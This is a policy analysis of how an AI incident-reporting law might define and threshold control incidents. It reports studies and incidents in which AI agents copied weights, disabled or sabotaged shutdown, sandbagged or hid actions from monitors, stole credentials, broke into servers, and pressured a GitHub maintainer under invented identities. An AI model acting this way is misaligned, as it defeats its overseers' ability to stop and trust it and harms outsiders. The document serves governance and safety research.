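The table shows why self-exfiltration needs its own entry. Opus 4.5 got weights onto the server in 32 runs but produced a working copy in only 6. A rule that required a working copy would have missed the other 26, although in each of them a complete model was already on a machine the agent had broken into. Replication can also happen without exfiltration. In some runs the agent downloaded the public weights directly to the target, so nothing left the original machine. A statute should therefore list moving weights and starting copies separately, and either should be enough to require a report.

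The entry on weights should also cover other models' weights. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026, Fortune) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights to a different server in up to 97 percent of trials when its task would otherwise have led to that model's shutdown. A clause limited to the agent's own weights would not cover such copying.

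The law should list self-replication as a reportable behaviour, although it has hardly ever happened without instruction. The main objection is that the law would therefore regulate a hypothetical event, but a rarely used clause would place little burden on developers, provided the exclusion for authorised copies is clear. Developers' own policies are also a weaker substitute than they used to be. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's current safety policy no longer includes autonomous replication among the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases. A stronger objection is that a clause covering every helper agent would produce useless reports, so the exclusion needs careful drafting.

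### Shutdown evasion

An AI system evades shutdown when it acts to prevent, delay or undo a shutdown. Taken literally, this definition covers an agent that runs one more command before it obeys an order to stop. A statute could narrow it to a system that disables or alters the means of stopping it, restarts itself after a stop, or carries on after an authorised order until someone has to stop it by other means. The last is easy to establish because the staff who had to cut off the system's access can confirm it.

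Talk about shutdown should not count as shutdown evasion. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether a model resists shutdown. One useful rule in them is to judge what the response tries to do about the shutdown, whatever its tone, because a polite answer can accompany a real attempt to avoid being turned off. However, the same instructions classify pleading and arguing as resistance. That makes sense for researchers studying a model's attitudes, but it would be too broad for a statute, because a model that objects and then stops has not evaded shutdown.

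The definition of shutdown evasion should also cover interference before anybody orders a shutdown and interference with the shutdown of another system. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShutdownMod* that an agent would get a perfect score on their test if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. In the experiments that Kahn reports, Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had worked well together. The definition should therefore refer to stopping "an AI system", which covers both the agent and any other model it protects.

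#### Bugs, false orders and conflicting instructions

Ordinary faults can look like shutdown evasion. An agent may freeze, the shutdown order may never reach it, or software that restarts failed jobs may bring it back. In their tests, Biyani and colleagues count an empty or malformed reply as no decision, and a reporting rule could treat these faults the same way. Evidence of evasion would be a log showing that the order reached the agent and what the agent did next.

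The order must also be genuine. A stop message inside a web page or a file may be an attacker's attempt to interrupt useful work, and an agent that ignores it is behaving correctly. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded sessions in which agents were working on software tasks, and tested seven models with and without a way to check the sender's digital signature. Separately, they hid false stop requests in data that the agents read. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

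| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a false request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the signature on a genuine request to stop, but continued in almost a quarter of cases when it could not. It also ignored nearly all the false requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every request, whoever sent it. A regulator who counted disobedience without considering whether the agent could identify the sender would penalise Fable 5 for caution that also protects it from attackers.

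Even so, an agent's doubt about who sent a shutdown order should not be a complete excuse. If the order came from the operator, then the operator could not stop the agent, and officials would want to know that whatever the reason. It is enough to exclude orders that were not genuine. Excluding every order the agent doubted would reward developers that gave their agents no way to check an order's source.

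The same reasoning applies to conflicting instructions, which were central to the best-known dispute about shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, sabotaged the shutdown, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Some commentators saw signs of a survival drive.

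Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models reach their outputs, objected in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models had two incompatible instructions: finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the wording:

- With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model went straight to the step that would shut it down in 7 percent of 1,000 runs.
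- When the prompt told it in advance to allow a shutdown, the figure rose to 84 percent.
- When the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it rose to 100 percent.
- It stayed at 100 percent when the prompt added that a newer model would replace the wiped one.

The team also counted actions other than sabotage as failures, including submitting answers early or looking at a file, so the first figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93 percent of the time. The clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The models' written reasoning supports the team's explanation. In 89 percent of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

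Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. Resistance to shutdown mostly fell but did not disappear, and Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that training rewards some models more for finishing tasks than for following instructions carefully. Google DeepMind's team tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than the team's own, which the team took as further evidence that the behaviour depends on phrasing. Critics replied in the comments that they had feared agents would avoid shutdown to finish their work, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. An explicit instruction may suppress that reasoning in one case without removing it in others.

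A reporting rule does not need to resolve this dispute about motive. Google DeepMind's team itself calls the result a legitimate concern about accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm. An operator who cannot stop an agent faces the same danger whether the cause is a survival drive or a badly written prompt. The exclusion for conflicting instructions should therefore cover only cases in which an authorised person told the agent to continue despite an order to stop. Otherwise, a developer could cite the original task as the conflicting instruction in almost every case.

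#### Later shutdown tests

Research in 2026 has not settled how often models resist. Kahn reports that another Google DeepMind study, published in March, traced much of the earlier scheming to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing. The UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz study in which models protected each other used no such language and still found high rates. In that study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when another model was present, compared with 1 percent when alone. The researchers don't know why, and suggest explanations ranging from role-play to a genuine preference.

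*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, gives the most useful figures for a drafter because it interrupts ordinary software work instead of testing a scenario about a model's survival. Across 63,000 tests with a signature check available, models failed to comply with between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of requests to stop, depending on the set of tasks. In sessions that real developers had recorded, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Common stated reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished. An order to stop that followed a low-budget warning sometimes made the agent hurry to finish.

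In most of the failures on the two benchmark datasets, the agent issued its next command without announcing a refusal, so a developer that searched its logs only for refusals would miss these failures. But Biyani and colleagues recorded the response to a single request and blocked the commands, so their results do not show whether an agent would have kept going after a second order.

These rates are the strongest argument against a broad clause. At the average rates in the study, a developer that issued 100,000 stop orders a month would see between 800 and 3,600 failures, nearly all of them trivial. Under the narrower definition, the developer would not have to report an agent that obeyed when the order was repeated, but would have to report one that altered its stop mechanism, even once. Listing that kind of evasion is well worth the effort, because every other plan for containing an agent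 depends on somebody being able to turn it off.

### Concealment

Concealment occurs when an AI system deliberately performs below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or hides what it has done from the people and tools that monitor it. A statute should define the two separately because proving them requires different evidence. Investigators can compare the false record left by a hidden action with a true one, but after sandbagging they have only a low test score to examine.

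#### Why a low score proves nothing

A model can score badly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, because it makes mistakes, or because the testers gave it poor tools. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best software built around models raised success on a set of coding tasks by almost 40 percent compared with a minimal set-up. A developer that improved its software between two tests would see a jump in measured ability even if the model had concealed nothing.

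Refusals also lower scores. In the self-replication experiments, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in 12 of the remaining 36. Its success rate is 33 percent excluding refusals and 15 percent counting them as failures. The lower figure is not evidence of concealment, because the model refused openly, as its developer may have trained it to do. The definition of concealment should exclude open refusals, ordinary errors and limits that the developer built in.

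Tools for detecting sandbagging have trouble with these distinctions. UK AISI tested monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning, and probes that look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. With small models, the probes worked well, but the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a more complex task, both lost accuracy. One likely reason is that models make more genuine errors on hard tasks, which a monitor can misclassify as sandbagging. An alarm from such a tool is a reason to investigate but should not start a reporting deadline on its own.

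#### What would justify a reasonable belief

For sandbagging, the "reasonable belief" standard in the New York and Illinois laws could require two findings together. The first is that the model performs differently when it appears to be in a test, and that engineers have ruled out refusals, prompts and tools as the cause. The second is some sign that the difference is deliberate, such as written reasoning about scoring low or a matching signal from an internal probe. The difference alone might have an innocent cause that nobody has found, and models that do their best on a test also commonly mention it in their reasoning.

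To look for such a gap, a developer needs tests that models do not easily recognise as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a transcript came from an evaluation. Transcripts from the two standard benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. Sessions from real developers' work, with a shutdown test added, scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine use. The model under test may notice different clues than these two models did, but replaying real work seems a promising way to get a fair comparison.

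One well-documented instance could be enough to identify concealment. If an agent reports that it stayed inside its sandbox but the network log shows that it left, the developer has evidence of both the action and the false report. Agents also misreport their work by mistake, for example by claiming to have run a check they skipped. The definition could exclude most of these errors by covering only false or missing records that hid a breach of the operator's limits. Deleting or altering a monitoring log should always count, since an agent rarely has an innocent reason to do so.

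#### The evidence that models conceal

UK AISI's evidence on unprompted sandbagging is reassuring but limited. The institute confirmed that models, including some several generations behind the frontier, can underperform subtly when told to. It then ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found none in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledges that a model could sandbag without writing anything the monitor would catch, and the review predates the models of 2026.

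Later evidence of hidden actions is stronger. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments, some models graded another model accurately when they thought people were watching, but inflated its scores or secretly saved its weights when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do work that would lead to the other model's shutdown, and explained why. That refusal may still be a problem for Haiku's operator, but it isn't concealment, because the operator knew what Haiku was doing. It belongs under shutdown evasion, if anywhere.

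The best reason to list concealment is that developers and regulators rely on tests and logs to judge everything else about a model. One confirmed case of sandbagging would cast doubt on the safety results for that model and perhaps for related models. The best reason against listing it is that developers control the evidence. A company that keeps no record of its models' reasoning, or never compares tests with real use, will rarely form a reasonable belief about sandbagging, while a more diligent competitor files reports and attracts criticism. A clause on hidden actions has less of this problem because victims and outside services often hold logs too. A legislature that wants a short list should include hidden actions and leave sandbagging to developers' regular safety reports until detection tools improve.

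### Unauthorised acquisition of computing power and credentials

An AI system makes an unauthorised acquisition when it obtains or uses computing power, credentials, accounts or money that its operator has not authorised it to use. The definition includes money because an agent can buy computing power as well as steal it, and because the US agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions. An operator can authorise only what it has the right to grant, so an instruction to use whatever the agent finds does not authorise it to use a stranger's password.

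Developers should have to report when an agent uses a credential it has come across, or copies it to a place where that agent or another could use it later. OpenAI's agents did the second when they kept Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account. Merely reading a credential should not be reportable. Agents often come across credentials that people have left in code, files and web pages, so developers would otherwise have to report a large share of ordinary research tasks.

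An agent's unauthorised use of a credential should be reportable whether the agent found the credential exposed or broke in to get it. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents used some credentials that people had carelessly exposed and took others by breaking in. A break-in shows more capability and usually does more damage, but the owner of an exposed key has not agreed to its use, and an agent that uses it has exceeded the limits of its task just as clearly. The report should distinguish the two because a break-in calls for a repair to the victim's software, while an exposed key mainly needs to be replaced.

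The innocent cases are those in which somebody gave permission. Some websites publish keys for any visitor to use, and developers often place credentials in an agent's working files for it to use. Hacking tests contain dummy credentials for the agent to steal. Companies also let agents rent more computing power within a budget. An engineer could check most of these cases quickly against a spending limit or a list of approved accounts. If an operator carelessly leaves a powerful password in the agent's files and the agent uses it for something that is not part of the task, that use should still be reportable.

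Good evidence is easier to find for unauthorised acquisition than for the other behaviours. Services record which credential opened an account and from what address, and cloud companies send bills. The agencies also recommend planting "canaries", decoys that no legitimate process would touch, to catch agents that have left their boundaries. If an agent uses a decoy password, its developer knows at once that something has gone wrong and that no real system has been harmed. The owner of a stolen credential may have logs that the developer lacks, so a report should identify the credential precisely enough for the owner to search for it.

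#### Tests and known cases

In its early replication tests, UK AISI found that models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks. By the third quarter of 2025, obtaining money and computing power was among the steps the best models handled most reliably, although the tasks were still simplified.

The 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues suggest that taking over a weakly defended machine is no longer the hard part. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 took full control of the server in all but one of their runs in the table. An agent must gain access to someone else's machine before it can install a copy there, so a clause on acquisition would usually require a report earlier than a clause on replication. For Opus 4.5, the acquisition clause would have applied to all 37 runs, including the 31 that produced no working copy.

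Outside the laboratory, the incidents of 2026 include several clear cases of agents built on OpenAI and Google models taking or guessing credentials. Cases of diverted computing power are less clear-cut. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face's computers in both May and July, but they were looking for a route to the internet or for answers, and OpenAI has not said they were gathering computing power to run more copies of themselves. The definition should not depend on that purpose, because Hugging Face had to clean its servers either way and investigators may need weeks to establish why the agents used them.

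A separate clause on unauthorised acquisition would partly duplicate cybersecurity laws, which already cover many break-ins, and companies may object to it for that reason. But those laws usually require the victim to report, and they do not cover an agent that overspends its operator's budget or takes control of its developer's own servers. Acquisition has the strongest case for inclusion of the four behaviours because it has happened repeatedly outside tests of that specific skill, leaves records with more than one organisation, and often precedes the others, so a legislature that could agree on only one behaviour should choose it.

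### Events that the list would miss

The four definitions would not cover every control incident. They would miss the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In those incidents, the Anthropic models did not copy themselves, evade a shutdown or take anybody's credentials, and the published accounts do not suggest that the models hid what they were doing.

As an alternative to a list, Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests that developers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before its public release. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack or loss of control. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would be a reportable incident. Ortega argues that an AI rule should set clear criteria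 for what counts as an incident and include near-misses, as the rules in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research do.

The approach would have worked well for the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI had written such a case for its tests. A claim that agents could not reach the internet from the test environment would have failed around 26 May, when staff noticed such access, without any need for a list of behaviours. Ortega's proposal applies only to publicly deployed systems, but he notes that developers could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

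Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims. A company that promises that its agents "cannot reach the internet during tests" has to report every escape, while one that promises only "appropriate safeguards" can argue that hardly anything weakens the claim. Two companies could have the same incident and only the more candid one would have to report it. A regulator could correct this by approving the claims in advance, but that would require expert staff and make the reporting rule close to a licensing requirement.

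A fixed list of behaviours sets the same minimum for every developer, and a general clause can cover what the list omits. The agencies' definition of a control incident could serve as that clause. With the behaviours listed separately, developers and officials would not have to argue about what the definition means by "significant" in the cases where delay is most dangerous. For example, a developer that found its model's weights on a stranger's server would have to report the discovery without first deciding whether it was significant.

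## Where to set the threshold: tests, near-misses and severity

A developer that knows which behaviours the law covers must still decide whether a particular event is serious enough to report. A legislature can require reports only when harm occurs, whenever the behaviour occurs, or also for near-misses, which are events that almost became incidents. Lowering the threshold brings earlier warnings and more reports. Two sets of tests from 2026 give some idea of how many more.

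### The UK AI Security Institute's July runs

On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated networks in which agents try to break in and find a protected piece of data. It had run seven models a total of 122 times. The institute counted 19 unrequested actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

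In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm, though it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The institute was one of two outside testers that disclosed such cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

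Anthropic's figures come from a much larger set of tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and in July disclosed three incidents. These came from six runs, four of which attacked the same company and counted as one incident. The review had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

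The table shows how many reports each threshold would have produced if it had applied to both organisations.

| What triggers a report | UK AISI's 122 runs | Anthropic's cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophic loss | 0 | 0 known |
| Unauthorised action against an outsider, one report per incident | 1 | 4 |
| The same, one report per run | 10 | 7 |
| The same, one report per action | 19 | No count published |

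The unit of reporting matters almost as much as the threshold. UK AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one agent's sustained activity. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one, so a rule requiring a report for each outside system probed would have produced thousands of reports from a single run. One report per incident, listing the number of runs, actions and targets, gives officials the same information.

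### How many reports a year

The Mitiga co-founder listed about 30 disclosures by four companies over four months, half of them involving an outsider. At that rate, the four companies would file roughly 90 reports a year under a behaviour trigger, or 45 if only events that reached an outsider counted. They would probably file none under California's harm clauses. These estimates could be too high, because some of the disclosures described old events, or too low, because companies may not have disclosed everything they found.

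Nobody has a comparable count of near-misses for AI agents, so the only guide is the ratio in other industries. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, there were between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one. Another estimate they cite is that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Applying these ratios to the 45 events that reached an outsider gives about 200 to 13,500 near-misses a year. Most of those 45 events did little harm, so they are only a stand-in for the harmful events in the hospital figures.

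An agency could handle even the upper figure if it had time to build the capacity. NASA's voluntary aviation scheme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, an average of over 40,000 a year, but it had decades to grow, and a new AI office would not. The 9.2 million flagged transcripts better show what happens if the threshold is too low. They contained four serious incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts, and Anthropic needed an AI model to sort through them. The developer therefore has to do the sorting, and the duty to report should apply to what remains.

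### Why the counts are not failure rates

UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2 percent of its runs. Anthropic's original review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500. The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but the two are not directly comparable. UK AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into somebody's systems. UK AISI also deliberately gave its agents open internet access, whereas Anthropic's models had been told they had none.

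Neither figure measures how often a product on sale would misbehave. Both organisations had told the models to hack something, and both had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Some of UK AISI's tasks were misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed they had no legitimate way to succeed. The institute also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. Anthropic later tested its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and a filter in its coding product would have blocked two. This suggests that the rate in ordinary use would be lower, although Anthropic was testing its own tools on attacks it already knew about.

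UK AISI's runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent's behaviour could therefore add several runs to the count, so the difference between Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35) is weaker evidence about the two models than it would be if the runs had been independent.

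*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains that such counts lack a denominator, such as the amount of use. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or detection or reporting may have improved. Regulators can compare self-driving cars because they know how many miles the cars have driven. For AI agents, a reporting form could ask for the number of comparable runs, their total duration, whether they had internet access and which safeguards were on. Duration matters because the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and counting one the same as a two-minute task would distort any rate.

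### Behaviour during tests

After its incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of them to study how its models behaved. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models in about 30 percent. If each instance were reportable, 1,000 runs with Mythos 5 would produce about 800 reports of the same finding, and Anthropic would have a good reason to run fewer tests. An exemption like California's, for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour, is sensible here. The overall result is still worth knowing, and a developer could include it in a periodic summary like those California already requires.

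The threshold is harder to set for behaviour that a sealed test was not meant to provoke. UK AISI notes that agents often explore their test environment to understand what they can access, and listing the files on a machine should not require a report. The seizure of OpenAI's own server was much more serious. A statute could treat behaviour as provoked only if the developer's written test plan named it beforehand. This would exempt an agent's attack on its assigned target but still require a report if the agent disabled the test's monitoring.

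The purpose of a test should no longer matter once the agent acts on an outside system or person, because the outsider never agreed to take part. Internet access alone is too low a threshold, since UK AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools. A better threshold is that the agent entered, altered or tried to break into an outside system without permission, or sent a real person or organisation something its operator had not authorised. That wording covers the GitHub case, the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. It also covers an attack that the outsider's defences stopped, because the developer's controls had failed by then.

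The duty to report should not depend on whether the model knew its target was real. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed they were in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their intended values and behaviour. Its later assessment was harsher. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. If the duty had depended on the model's belief, a developer could have decided in good faith in July that it had nothing to report.

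### A trial of reporting criteria on real incidents

Most arguments about thresholds rely on imagined cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, instead wrote a set of criteria and applied it to ten documented incidents. The criteria form a flowchart that asks the following:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident in an excluded area, such as military use?
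3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, exfiltration of model weights, or loss of developer control? If so, it escalates at once, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
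7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

For each incident, the researchers asked which criterion would have applied and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied the details to see when the answer changed. They classified five of the ten incidents as "escalate", which calls for international coordination; two as "alert", which calls for shared information or support; and three as "discard".

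The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had an obvious role, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. Only the near-miss criterion produced an alert for another case, which a harm trigger would probably have missed because little harm had occurred. Security researchers had found an exposed database at Moltbook, an agent platform, and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens (keys that let software into an account).

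The study's loss-of-control case is less encouraging. An autonomous coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. Loss of developer control is supposed to be escalated at once, but the case ended as an alert, perhaps because nobody could show that an unknown developer had lost control. A reporting rule would have the same problem unless its trigger was based on what the agent did.

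Gomez and colleagues conclude that existing rules miss incidents for four reasons. Many rules require confirmed harm even when the developer cannot see what happens, for example after a model's weights leave its systems. Most assess incidents one at a time. Some thresholds are too vague to test against data, or so high that they exclude moderate harm. Finally, rules built around single events cannot handle continuous harms with no clear start or end, such as the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users.

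The study is useful for finding gaps but cannot show how well its criteria would work in practice. The researchers chose the ten incidents, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. All ten had already attracted attention, so the study doesn't show how many trivial events would also meet the criteria. It also tested whether an incident needed an international response, which is a higher threshold than needing a report to a national authority.

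### Severity scales for loss of control

The study also exposed a problem with severity scales, as the one it used could not combine scores across categories of harm. Two incidents, one involving mass-produced sexual deepfakes and the other psychological harm from chatbots, scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any by the scale's numerical descriptions. Both escalated only because the researchers had grouped many small events and judged the total to be severe.

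Control incidents fit such scales, which measure harm to people and property, even less well. An agent that takes over its developer's server scores close to zero. DORA, the EU's financial regulation on digital resilience, is a better model because it uses several facts that a company can measure soon after an event. Gomez and colleagues list its thresholds for a major incident, which include effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a cost above €100,000. A scale for control incidents could similarly be based on whether the agent reached an outsider, whether it defeated monitoring or a means of stopping it, how long it acted before anyone noticed, and who or what stopped it.

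Gomez and colleagues also propose a test of reversibility that works well for AI agents. The test covers, in order, whether anyone has contained the incident, restored control and undone the technical damage, and whether society has recovered. UK AISI terminated all its test runs within an hour of the alert, and GitHub helped it remove what the agent had left behind. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a related model version nine days after it recognised its agents at Hugging Face. By this test, the OpenAI incident was much more severe, although neither incident injured anyone.

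A severity score is better suited to deciding how urgently officials should respond than to deciding whether a developer must report. Many of the facts needed to calculate the score are unknown on the first day, so requiring a developer to calculate it before reporting would give the developer another reason to wait.

### Whether to require reports of near-misses

Besides the volume of reports, the Frontier Model Forum gives two arguments for leaving most near-misses to voluntary channels. If the definition is open-ended, companies will interpret it differently, and officials will be unable to compare their reports. Companies will also share fewer concerns with each other if sharing one can create a legal duty to report it.

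Some of the Forum's experience supports the second argument. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and it credits the agreement with concrete safety and security improvements. As of May 2026, however, it had tried the arrangement only among its members and was still exploring how to share information with governments, so an authority that relied on this channel would not have heard about a near-miss through it.

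Those who favour wider reporting want to learn from incidents that a threshold based on harm would exclude. Wei and Heim observe that near-miss schemes are usually voluntary but could be mandatory, and they note agreement in the literature that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near-misses. Gomez and colleagues make the stronger case for mandatory reporting, arguing that usually only the developer can see a danger before it causes harm, and that the developer has the least incentive to report it.

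Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The US railway regulator copied the successful aviation scheme and had NASA run it too, but only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

Mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, points to the EU's aviation rules, which combine both kinds, take a non-punitive approach to reporters and require their identities to be removed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protection or regulatory credit to companies that disclose near-misses. Governments are also treating reporting as voluntary for now. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) reports that Singapore's proposed pilot would let countries contribute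 according to their interests and capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades governments' AI rules, treats explicit coverage of near-misses and having a reporting law as separate criteria.

The Forum is right about ordinary anomalies, such as an agent that tries a blocked website once and gives up. Its argument is much weaker when an agent attempts one of the listed behaviours and is stopped only by luck, an outsider or the last safeguard. The law should require reports of those near-misses. The GitHub maintainer who refused the malicious code was an outsider, and UK AISI could not have counted on the next maintainer being as careful. Developers could report other near-misses as totals in a periodic summary and share the details voluntarily. To address the Forum's worry about sharing, the statute could base the duty on the event itself, so that discussing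 it with other companies would neither create nor satisfy the duty.

### Small events that are serious together

A threshold applied to one event at a time can miss a serious pattern. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. One such upload may not deserve a report, but 53 suggest a fault that could expose many more images. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded only 30 incidents of all kinds since 2022, so any total depends heavily on whether such cases count as one incident or 53.

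DORA requires financial companies to combine incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues adapt the idea to AI. They would group events that occur within a set period and share a technical fault, model capability or context. A developer would then file one report for the 53 uploads and update the total. The root cause is often unknown at first, so a rule should also allow grouping by visible features, such as a shared target, method or test environment.

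Some patterns are visible only across companies. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (2026) connects this with its earlier reporting on breaches at three laboratories, all three involving a single vendor. Each laboratory might have treated its own breach as an isolated mistake. If reports had been required to name the vendor that built the test, an authority could have noticed the connection from the second report and warned the vendor's other customers.

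For behaviour that happens constantly at a low level, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method that banks use for fraud. Banks expect some losses and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. A developer could likewise track how often its agents try to get around network restrictions, per 100,000 hours of work, and report a sustained rise. Developers would first need enough data to establish a normal rate. The regulator should set the tolerance, or at least approve it, because a developer with badly behaved agents would otherwise start from a high baseline.

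### Incidents involving several agents

It makes sense for one report to cover a whole operation, however many agents were involved. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to CNA. A separate report on each would be excessive, and a report on only the agent that did the most damage would leave out how they worked together. Agents could count as part of the same operation if they exchanged messages, used the same accounts or servers, or built on what another agent had left behind. Under that rule, the agents that reused accounts in UK AISI's tests would belong in one report even though they ran separately.

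Setting the threshold is harder when an incident involves agents from different companies. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes an incident through one failure. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without explicit agreement. No algorithm had malfunctioned, so each company could truthfully have said that its own system was working.

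A similar gap could arise with control incidents. If one company's agent left instructions on a public site and another company's agent followed them, the first company would see only a harmless message and the second might classify the event as prompt injection, so possibly neither would report it. Each developer should have to report its own agent's part, even if it has not established which agent was responsible, and include any account names, addresses or messages that would let officials match the two reports.

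### How to tell that a threshold is wrong

The authority can easily spot over-reporting in its own files. The backlog grows, many reports have the same cause, and officials close a large share without acting. If most reports in one category are trivial, the authority can raise the threshold for that category or move it to the periodic summary.

Under-reporting leaves no such trail, so an authority needs information from outside the developers. It could compare the developers' reports with incidents that victims, researchers and outside testers find independently. Suppose developers file 30 reports, outsiders find 20 incidents, and 15 incidents appear on both lists. The developers have reported three-quarters of the incidents outsiders found, which suggests that their 30 reports are also about three-quarters of the true total, or around 40 incidents. The estimate would work best for incidents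 that involve outsiders and would reveal little about what happens inside sealed tests. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends public support for independent incident databases, partly to check industry's reports in this way.

Aviation shows that good coverage is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other systems supplement the main one. No authority yet has enough independent sources to make such an estimate for AI agents.

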